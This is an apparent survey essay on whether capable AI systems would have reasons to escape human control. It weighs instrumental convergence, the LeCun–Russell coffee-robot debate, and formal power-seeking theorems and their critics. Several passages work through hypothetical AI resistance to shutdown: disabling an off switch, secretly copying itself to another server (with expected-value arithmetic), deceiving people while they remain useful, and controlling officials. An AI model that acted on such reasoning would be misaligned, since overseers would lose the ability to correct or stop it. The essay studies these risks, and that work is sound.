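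High benchmark scores cannot show which motive spread, because a reward-seeker that has learned that graders like honesty will also give honest answers in tests. Højmark and colleagues worry that alignment training may teach a model only what its graders reward. The resistance to harmful personas is somewhat better evidence, since the good behaviour survived pressure to abandon it. A more decisive experiment would combine the two lines of research by teaching one copy of a model trained on good traits that graders now reward overconfident answers, then testing whether that copy stays honest.

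### From wanting reward to wanting control

Even a model that sought reward in everything it did would not necessarily want people gone, because people set its tasks and run the machines that score it. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a common reaction to o3's reasoning late in its capabilities training was that the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and therefore less worrying. An episode is a single attempt at a task, and a model that cares only about its score on the current attempt gains nothing from still running next week. It also has little reason to take over a data centre if its task is to finish a coding exercise in the next hour.

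A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined an AI health coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The coach might set its own reward signal to infinity and wipe out humanity so that nobody could reset it. It might leave the formula alone and force the user to exercise forever. Or it might suggest sensible routines and offer encouragement. The post's author replied that even the sensible coach could be a reward-seeker. In a situation that no grader covers, such a system might behave well by doing what it predicts a good grader would reward.

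Several further conditions could turn reward-seeking into a motive to escape control. One is that the model cares about rewards beyond the current attempt, which it would lose if people shut it down or retrained it. Longer tasks could have a similar effect even on a model that cares only about the current attempt, because people have more time to interrupt it.

A model might also come to care about the reward signal itself, as the first health coach does. Højmark and colleagues think that, in the extreme case, a reward-seeker might try to seize the process that assigns its reward, and people who could restore the grader would then be in its way. They also describe models that seek approval only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Such a model would have no reason to keep pleasing its graders once they could no longer affect that goal. Their measurements do not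 distinguish this kind of model from one that wants approval for its own sake, although the two could behave very differently if oversight lapsed.

There is some evidence that cheating for reward can lead to other bad behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models which learned to exploit their graders also became misaligned in other ways, to varying degrees. A small version of Olmo was among the most misaligned, although vigji found no rise in reward-seeking in that model family. Still, general misbehaviour falls far short of a stable effort to gain control.

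Training could also reinforce power-seeking directly. *Physics of RL* notes that its reasoning applies equally to seeking power as a means to other ends, if that helps on enough of the training tasks. A mathematics problem offers little opportunity to seek power, but a long job on a company's servers might reinforce it if agents that acquired wider permissions or more computing power finished more of the work. By the Price equation, resistance to shutdown would also spread if it appeared in some attempts and those attempts tended to score better. Developers can check their training tasks for such patterns and change the scoring, but that would not remove the motive if a model could work out, from some quite different goal, that human control was an obstacle to that goal.

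## Whether almost any goal gives a reason to escape human control

A model could have a reason to resist shutdown even if no training task ever rewarded resistance. It would need only a goal that it can't reach while it is off, and people who might turn it off before it reaches that goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom gave this argument its standard form, which doesn't require the machine to resent anyone.

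### How a harmless goal produces the reason

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he used the example of a robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible. Staying switched on is only one of its instrumental goals. If its owner gave it the added goal of playing draughts, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. More computing power would help it play better, and money would pay for books and tutors. Finding a better algorithm takes effort once but helps in every later game, so the robot gains most by improving itself early.

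Counteracting a system's tendency to improve itself may be harder than it sounds. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a hypothetical designer who gives a system a revulsion against changing its own code. If better code would still serve its goal, the system could build a second program to do the work without changing its own code.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that the same few instrumental goals are useful in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He thinks that for software, keeping the same goal matters even more than survival, because an agent loses little when one copy is deleted if another copy still pursues that goal.

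The words "a wide range of situations" leave room for exceptions. An agent with good expert advice may not need to become more intelligent, and one without easy ways to gather resources may do better to leave them alone. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. Omohundro also allows for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thinks they hardly matter for real systems.

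Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist. An instrumental goal in his sense is like filing a tax return, which helps people with most of their other aims by keeping them out of trouble, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### Indifference is enough

Omohundro argues that if an engineer keeps trying to unplug the chess robot, the robot has a reason to kill him, and a goal that counts only chess wins gives no weight to his life. The robot doesn't need to hate him. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point, describing the problem as indifference, not malice. People matter to such a system because they can switch it off or rewrite it, or might build a rival that would compete with it for resources.

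Farmers who mow hay meadows early kill corncrake chicks, even though they don't dislike the birds. Some farmers in Scotland accept payments to mow later in the season. The payment gives the birds enough weight in the decision to change when the farmers mow, without making them love the birds. Omohundro similarly proposes adding terms to a system's goal that give weight to other people's interests, and backing them up with laws and enforcement.

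The argument therefore shows that a model needn't be hostile to have a reason to escape human control, but not that trained models are indifferent to people. A model that learned from human writing, and that its developers then rewarded for honesty and care, may well give some weight to people's interests. It would then matter whether that weight exceeds what the model would gain by overriding them.

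### The objection from evolution

The best-known objection is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun. They argue that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. People associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our primate ancestors gain social rank, which in turn helped them reproduce. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

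Evidence from other animals supports this. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, who are no cleverer, often fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the two occur together in humans because our intelligence came from a competitive process.

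This is a strong argument against the idea that intelligence includes a desire for power, which is how many people picture the danger. It is weaker against Omohundro and Bostrom, who don't assume such a desire. LeCun made a better argument against them in the online discussion of the article. He asked why orangutans, which are clever and have goals, don't try to dominate one another if instrumental reasons are powerful. A plausible answer is that an orangutan feeding on scattered fruit trees has little to gain from ruling others. But that answer partly supports LeCun, because it means an instrumental reason can be too weak to matter, depending on the agent's circumstances.

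### Fetching the coffee

In the same discussion, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun by describing a toy world in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small probability that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button, even if nobody has built in hatred or a survival instinct.

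Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it returns. If the robot leaves the human alone, it can expect 1 − p. If it presses the button, it gets 1, which is better for any p above zero. This result assumes that pressing the button loses the robot nothing. If pressing lowers the robot's expected value by c, it can expect 1 − c and should press only if c is less than p.

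Most of the replies to Russell are claims about c. Zador pointed out that killing people is risky because other people will retaliate. If p is 1 per cent and retaliation would stop the robot 5 per cent of the time, pressing the button yields 0.95 and leaving it alone yields 0.99. LeCun would make the cost part of the robot's objective by adding terms that forbid harm. He thinks only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without such terms, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. He would also make sure people could add more terms when something went wrong.

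Zador also argued that an all-powerful robot would have no need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that people want to avoid that outcome too. In the terms used here, Zador gave a reason to doubt *removal*, but the robot he described would still *override* people.

LeCun also observed that once the coffee has arrived, the robot no longer has a reason to stay on, and anyone can turn it off. That is true if the robot's goal is then complete. Bostrom had already considered a harder case, an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and maximises the probability that it has done so. After making the last paperclip, it can count them again, then test whether the count was right. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never stops. So limiting the amount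 of coffee may not be enough unless designers also limit the effort the robot puts into making sure.

Two of LeCun's answers concern whether the machine would win a conflict with humans. He argues that machines are vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. If so, broad capability would be a disadvantage in a fight. This is true in chess, where a specialised engine beats a general assistant. But a machine defending against a general agent has to anticipate fraud, hacking and persuasion, and a machine that can do all that is no longer very specialised.

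Russell's best evidence that people do give powerful systems bad objectives was Facebook, LeCun's employer at the time. When LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, Russell replied that it had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective. LeCun thought the episode unremarkable, since the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them. Both readings are fair, because competent people did choose a bad objective and were able to replace it. They succeeded partly because the ranking software could not resist being changed, whereas an agent of the kind Omohundro describes would have a reason to prevent the correction that LeCun relies on.

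Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that the two sides might differ mainly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the objectives right, and Russell was not. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner, writing as turntrout, complained that nobody had noticed they should have been debating the *probability* that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it. Russell had proved that even a goal as ordinary as fetching coffee can give a system a reason to disable people, and LeCun and Zador had shown that a modest penalty can outweigh that reason. Neither side had estimated how p and c would compare in a real system.

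### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has hardly changed his view. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents in that year's security incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He may be right about who is to blame, but this doesn't answer Russell's argument, because the coffee robot is also doing exactly what its owner asked.

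At an event in Seoul in October, LeCun called AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to a Korean-language report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI improves gradually, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. But he doesn't expect AI to stay this limited. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain, and that people "will still be their boss", directing AI systems as a professor directs research students. His long-term confidence must therefore rest on people choosing good objectives.

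In 2019 LeCun also argued that developers train AI systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then run without regard to it. This is still some reason to doubt the assumption that a trained network contains a goal. But the argument would not apply to his own plan for future AI, which includes a module that scores outcomes and an agent that searches for the actions with the best score. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* objects that several components of the built-in score work directly against human control.

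### What breadth adds

A chess engine shows instrumental convergence on a small scale. Its queen is useful in almost every plan, so it gives the queen up only for something better. In the comments on *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post sceptical of the thesis, one reader suggests that a dangerous program differs from this engine in reasoning in terms of nature rather than chess.

Suppose a company gives a chess engine and a general agent the same goal, to win as many online games as possible by midnight on Sunday. Each wins ten games an hour. On Friday at noon, an engineer emails to say that the server will shut down at noon on Saturday. Each system would lose 36 hours of play, or 360 wins. The engine carries on as before because it can only process chess positions, not emails. The general agent can read the message, work out the loss and think of ways to avoid it, such as asking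 for a later date or copying itself to another machine.

If the goal is whatever the company asked for, both systems have the same reason, and breadth only lets the agent notice it. But the engine's own objective is to find strong moves in the position it has been given, and losing the server on Saturday won't make Friday's moves any weaker. The forum post makes a related point about AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing simulated games against itself. A variant that also tried to acquire more computers would have gained nothing in those games, so training would probably have discarded it. Breadth therefore also makes it possible to have goals about the world, such as the number of games won by Sunday, because a system must be able to represent the world before it can have such goals.

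The Utrecht critics of Omohundro concede this. Responsible Intelligent Systems argues that a chess program's goal means nothing off the board, but adds that anyone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people shouldn't be surprised if it kills its opponent. Bostrom likewise thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons that apply to it.

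A program can resist control without being broadly capable. Conficker, a computer worm that spread in 2008, had very narrow abilities, yet it turned off Windows security services to protect itself. Its programmers had worked out why it should do this and written the behavior into the code, which nobody has to do for a general agent.

An agent that notices a reason to avoid shutdown may still not act on it. A system that understands the engineer's email probably also understands that the company would not want it to hide on another server. If its goal includes doing what the company wants, that knowledge is a reason to accept the shutdown. A goal can also include a condition that removes the reason to resist. "Win as many games as you can *while the server is on*" gives the agent no reason to keep the server on, and people attach conditions like this to most of the jobs they give, usually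 without saying so.

Whether "almost any goal" is right therefore depends on how one counts goals. The sceptical forum post claims that a mind picked at random from all those able to run a paperclip factory would run it well enough to pass the test and then do nothing in particular. Commenters replied that developers select systems for getting things done rather than picking at random, and that this favours planners that look for useful intermediate steps. Mathematicians have since tried to count goals more carefully, with theorems about which goals make it best to keep options open.

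### When people are useful to the goal

People can also be useful to an agent. The chess agent needs someone to pay its electricity bill and replace its failed disks, and if its goal is to beat strong human players, it needs those players alive. But an engineer who plans to switch off its server is still an obstacle to its goal.

An agent in this position might cooperate for years. Bostrom warns that cooperation based on usefulness lasts only as long as the usefulness. If an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi comes to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would change at once, with no warning from its earlier good conduct. *Instrumental Convergence* describes a similar sequence, in which an AI first hires people for small jobs that arouse no suspicion, then uses them to build supply chains that no longer need people. When this becomes possible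 depends on robotics and manufacturing as well as intelligence. Until then, the agent has a reason not to remove people, because it needs their labour, but it has much less reason not to deceive them.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's power to override an AI reduces how much of its goal it can expect to achieve. Whatever settled goal the AI has, there is always a chance that someone will revoke it, so the AI gains something by reducing that chance. Clark stresses that this doesn't determine how the AI would do so. It might remove the people, comply with them, make itself indispensable or influence their decisions, depending on which is easiest. If no way of reducing the chance is worthwhile, the AI has only something like a regret.

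With the same goal, the chess agent could do better on Friday by asking for a postponement or by secretly copying itself, depending on how well the company watches its servers. Suppose a request has a 30 per cent chance of success, so it is worth 108 wins on average. Copying would save all 360 wins if it worked, but if the engineer found out, he would shut the agent down immediately, and it would lose the 240 wins it could still have had before Saturday noon. With an 80 per cent chance of escaping notice, copying is worth 288 − 48, or 240 wins, and beats asking. At 50 per cent it is worth 180 − 120, or 60, and asking is better.

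Clark's most original claim is that even a benevolent goal can give an AI a reason to escape human control. An AI that wants human welfare can't achieve it by killing everyone, but it could still control the people able to override it, so that humans keep their formal authority but never manage to use it. Suppose 1,000 officials can stop an AI that is maximising the total welfare of 8 billion people. Even if gaining control of those officials destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 8 million. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the officials would otherwise stop the AI and lose all the welfare it was pursuing, the AI would see the expected gain from controlling them as 80,000 times the loss.

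Clark states several conditions for the argument. The AI must add up welfare across people, so the conclusion would differ for a goal that gave special weight to self-government. Its preferences must be complete, which excludes agents with the preferential gaps that Elliott Thornley describes. It must also see no value in being corrected, and designers have the best chance of breaking this last condition. Russell proposes building systems that are uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear.

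The coffee robot can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it doubts its order. Suppose it estimates a 10 per cent chance that the order is a mistake, perhaps because the coffee is for someone with a heart condition. A mistaken delivery would be worth −5, compared with 1 for a correct one. The human switches the robot off in 90 per cent of the mistaken cases and, through carelessness, in 2 per cent of the others. The robot can then expect 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, if it disables the switch, and 0.882 − 0.05, or about 0.83, if it doesn't. But once it puts the chance of a mistake below about 0.4 per cent, it expects to lose more from careless interruptions than it gains from corrections, so it again has a reason to disable the switch.

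## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

The best-known of these theorems is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Alex Turner, the lead author, is the critic who complained that LeCun and Russell never discussed probabilities. The idea is that an agent can bring about many outcomes while it is on, but only one once it is off. So if you know nothing about its goal, you should expect that reaching the goal involves staying on.

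### A robot with six places to end up

Suppose a robot stands in a hall with an off switch and two doors. The left door leads to a corridor with two rooms, and the right door to a corridor with three. The doors lock behind the robot, and it stays permanently in the room it picks. The five rooms and shutdown make six possible end states. Each has a random value between 0 and 1, and the robot chooses the one with the highest value.

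Each of the six end states is equally likely to have the highest value, so the best one is shutdown in one case out of six, a room on the left in two, and a room on the right in three. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone in five cases out of six, although nobody gave it a preference for staying on.

The result doesn't depend on how the values are spread. There are 720 ways to assign any six different numbers to the six end states. The highest number lands on shutdown in 120 of them, on a state on the left in 240, and on a state on the right in 360.

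### The theorem itself

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A reward function R gives every state a number. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

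They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total the agent can expect if it starts from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't influence that reward. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula averages over the reward functions the agent might have, so power measures how well the agent could do from s when its goal isn't known in advance. For the robot, the power of each position is the average of the highest value it can still reach.

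| Robot's position | End states within reach | Chance that the best one is there | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Left corridor | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Right corridor | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

"Most reward functions" also needs a definition, since there are infinitely many. Turner and colleagues take one reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, as with the 720 arrangements above. One action tends to be better than another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the other. The proof pairs each shuffle that makes shutdown best with a different one that makes a particular room best, by swapping the rewards of shutdown and that room. The shuffles that favour shutdown can therefore never outnumber those that favour the room.

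The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, such agents tend to end up in the larger set. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown when several other lasting states are available. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dodging a nearby ghost is best under most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's score.

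Being far-sighted matters here, because at γ = 0 the robot would compare only the three places it can reach in one step, and shutdown would be best in one case out of three. In one small environment in the paper, the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of goals and is a detour for the rest, so it is not a tautology that optimal agents seek power.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any of this supports fears of catastrophe. He first points out that a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that an agent would disempower people. The robot is alone in its building, so the example can't show whether it would take anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they admit that they don't yet formally understand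 when seeking power disempowers others. Power in their sense is also useful to an agent with a benign goal, such as saving the whales.

This is a good objection to using the theorem for the fourth step, that a system would go far enough to leave people powerless. It is a weaker objection to using it for the second step, because an agent that refuses to be switched off has overridden the people who tried, whatever it does afterwards.

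His next objection is that engineers could change the result by multiplying states. They could replace the off switch with a door to "Dreamland", a network of 100 harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can move among but never leave. The robot would then have 105 possible end states, and the best one would be in Dreamland in 100 of 105 cases, or about 95 per cent. By the same reasoning that made the robot avoid the off switch, it should now lock itself in Dreamland.

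Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with a dilemma. If they accept the result, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see a hundred ways of counting sheep as much the same. If all the Dreamland states share one value, Dreamland is again best in 1 case of 6. But this reply depends on an assumption about what agents care about, not just on counting states.

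The second reply is surely right, and it weakens the theorem as a forecast. An agent trying to cure Alzheimer's disease would stay out of Dreamland because counting sheep would not help it find a cure, regardless of how many rooms there are elsewhere. This is the informal argument about instrumental goals again, and it needs a premise about the kinds of goals agents have.

The last objection is the most serious. We can't predict how a particular agent will behave from facts about shuffled values, because the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If those two values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are added as options, helping comes out on top in only a quarter of all shuffles. That doesn't make him 75 per cent likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and an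 AI's training doesn't assign its values at random either.

Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

A defender can answer that the counting argument still holds under more realistic assumptions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one outcome to others. If each setting that leads to shutdown can be turned into n settings that lead elsewhere,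 with no duplicates, then at least n times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it, and n is 5 for the robot.

This condition is very easy to meet. A robot that rolls a die to choose among six end states, one of which is shutdown, meets it and avoids shutdown five times out of six. But it would be odd to say that the robot has a drive to stay on, because it wouldn't give up anything to keep its options open, whereas an agent that valued those options for the sake of its goal would.

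Turner and Tadepalli also connect their result to breadth of capability. A good training method can produce agents for many different tasks, so changing the reward changes where the agent ends up. Their example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An early method called DQN never got its agents out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could send them to another. A method that explores better can train an agent to fetch a key in the first room or a sword several rooms away, depending on which carries the larger reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced training will, for most reward settings, produce agents that seek power in the real world.

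But developers choose the setting. Most oven temperatures would ruin a meringue, but cooks can still make one because they choose the temperature. The result would be alarming if developers had only rough control over the setting, and retargetability doesn't measure how precise their control is.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) deals more directly with the effect of training. Training rules out some goals but leaves every goal under which the agent's training behaviour would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

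Suppose a trained agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. It can reach n states that it could keep returning to, and it never met any of them, or shutdown, in training. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the n states produces a new goal that fits the training data just as well, because neither state appears there. Under the new goal, the agent does better by carrying on, since it can collect the high reward repeatedly but would get the shutdown reward only once. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent if there are nine such states.

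The proof needs several assumptions, all of which Krakovna and Kramar list:

- The agent learns a goal, and training picks it at random from all those that fit.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent is far-sighted.
- It can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The ban on negative rewards matters because if every step carried a negative reward, as when a developer penalises delay, shutdown would stop the losses. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the goal is chosen at random, and CoinRun gives him some support. The agent there learned a goal close to what its developers wanted, though still the wrong one, rather than an arbitrary goal that happened to fit. Developers can also include shutdown requests in training and reward compliance, so that the value of shutdown is no longer free to vary. Thorstad expects unintended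 goals to become rarer as systems train in more kinds of environment. If he is right, broad training makes the theorem's assumptions less likely to hold, though no amount of training covers every situation.

So the work on trained agents only partly closes the gap that Thorstad found. It gives a precise reason why good behaviour in training might not carry over to a new kind of shutdown decision, but n/(n + 1) is a share of possible goals, not the probability that a real system resists shutdown.

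### What follows if desires are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad disputes. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. No choice is guaranteed, because for any option she has, infinitely many desires would make it the best one. But he finds three biases in her likely choices.

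Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose she has three options: one with a certain result and two gambles, each with four equally likely results. If the strengths of her desires for the different results follow the same bell curve, the certain option is best about 40 per cent of the time and each gamble about 30 per cent. An average of four results is rarely extreme, so a gamble is less likely to be either the best option or the worst. It is unclear what this implies for people. A plan to exterminate humanity would leave a great deal to chance, because it would depend on how humanity responded.

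In many decisions she also leans towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom expected. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the general principle behind his expectation, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for any of 29 others, today's prize has only a 1 in 30 chance of being the best, so she will probably wait. This resembles Turner's result, but Gallow stresses that it isn't a bias towards survival. An earlier draft of his paper describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette allows more later choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play it than to take the safe option,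 even though it may kill her.

Gallow also proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. As a commenter on the draft explained, this doesn't contradict Turner, because instrumental convergence concerns how the best plan begins. The robot in the hall is as likely to prefer any particular room to shutdown as the reverse, but five of its six plans begin by leaving the switch alone.

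The commenter also offered a harder case, in which an agent has a million steps to change the world and can spend early steps on technology or resources that give it more control later. Gallow replied that power-seeking plans are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter then revised the case to remove both biases. Every action has a predictable result, and better technology adds no choices, but spending one step on it makes each later change ten times as large. Most random desires would still seem to favour the upgrade, since it uses only one step in a million.

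Even so, one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. Gallow concludes that the biases give some reason for worry but only weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### When power does predict behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis with a definition of power that doesn't depend on counting states. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it could produce every probability distribution over outcomes that it could produce in the other, and some more. An agent that maximises expected utility and has random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. If the extra power helps with whatever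 the agent might want, as money or computing power roughly does, the agent is certain to choose the more powerful position (ignoring agents that are indifferent between all outcomes). It would even accept some small risk to reach that position.

By this definition, Dreamland does not rank above the two doors, however many rooms it has, because each side contains outcomes that the robot can't get on the other. But survival ranks above shutdown if an agent can stay on, do nothing, and get whatever would have happened if it had been shut down.

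That proviso fails for an agent that cares how an outcome came about. If it wants people to switch it off when they choose to, it can't get that outcome by staying on against their wishes. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power as such, but argues that if we know nothing about its goals, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. That is reasonable for an unknown agent, but developers who have trained a system to accept correction know something about its goals, even if they can't be sure the training worked.

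Options also often can't be ranked by power. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes from one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes equally and hates the tenth does better by ruling out the tenth, which makes a good result certain instead of 92 per cent likely. An agent that likes only one outcome does better by raising that outcome's probability, which gives it a 25 per cent chance instead of 11. Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank every such pair and still predict which position an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Most real choices involve trade-offs like this one.

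The prediction is stronger when near-absolute power is within reach, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Whatever the agent wants, that position is close to the best possible. Suppose an agent expects to get 0.3 of what it wants by cooperating, and nothing if it tries to seize power and fails. If success would give it everything it wants, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds 30 per cent. If rivals and human defences would limit it to 0.35 even when it succeeds, the chance has to exceed about 86 per cent.

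One agent can have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could have whatever topping they asked for. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. An agent whose goals conflict with people's could therefore have near-absolute power only if people were powerless to stop it.

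### Whether breadth brings that power closer

Broad capability is close to a precondition for near-absolute power, because bringing about almost any outcome requires many kinds of competence. A chess engine can't get there by becoming better at chess. Turner and colleagues make a version of this point for agents that are still learning how their environment works. Suppose an environment has five possible end states with random values between 0 and 1. An agent that acts at random can expect a value of 1/2. One that knows how to reach three of the end states can expect 3/4, and one that can reach all five can expect 5/6. Similarly, if the robot in the hall could open only the left-hand door, shutdown would be best in 1 of 3 cases. If it learned to open the right-hand door too, shutdown would be best in 1 of 6.

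In the same numbers, each extra skill adds less than the one before, and the calculation doesn't include other agents. People are broadly capable, and nobody is close to absolute power, largely because everyone else is broadly capable too. An assistant that could do every office job about as well as a good employee would be in much the same position. If three companies ran equally broad agents, each would be an obstacle to the other two unless they worked together. To gain near-absolute power, an agent would need a large lead over everyone able to resist, and the permissions or weak defences that would let it use that lead. Christiano's forecast of a takeover concerns systems *much better* than people at almost everything, so it assumes such a lead as well as breadth.

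A large lead would still not make every agent try to seize power. If the agent in the earlier example expected to get 95 per cent of what it wanted by cooperating, an attempt to seize even absolute power would be worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeded 95 per cent.

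## Whether a capable system would act on that reason

Money would help most people with most of their plans, yet hardly anyone robs a bank. Thorstad says he would not rob one tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He uses the example to separate three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help agents achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
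- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently powerless.

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves directly from the usefulness of power to its pursuit. But power can be useful for one goal while an agent has several. To predict a robbery, you need to know how much someone wants the money and also how little he minds the harm. (The theorems about power-seeking avoid this problem by putting everything an agent values into one reward function, but then they have to guess what is in it.)

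It is harder still to show that a system would pursue money or power to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad, for example, pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people pursue it at great expense to others, and almost nobody seeks control over all of humanity. Most people would find such control unappealing even if they could have it.

One weakness in this analysis is that the danger may not require "a wide range of agents" to seek power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad criticises, claims only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans. If 1,000 separately trained systems each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to take power, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This calculation does not apply to copies of a single model, because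 they share whatever dispositions training gave them. A willing system would also still have to overcome everyone else's defences, and the other systems might help the defenders.

### Which plans work and which plan the system picks

Some people who expect disaster think the danger lies in the task, whatever the AI is like. They argue that if someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some enormous technological feat, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone.

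But a system does not have to pick a plan at random. Its psychology determines which plan it chooses, although the world determines which plans would work and how often. "Psychology" here means anything that affects the choice, including goals, habits and search methods, and doesn't imply feelings.

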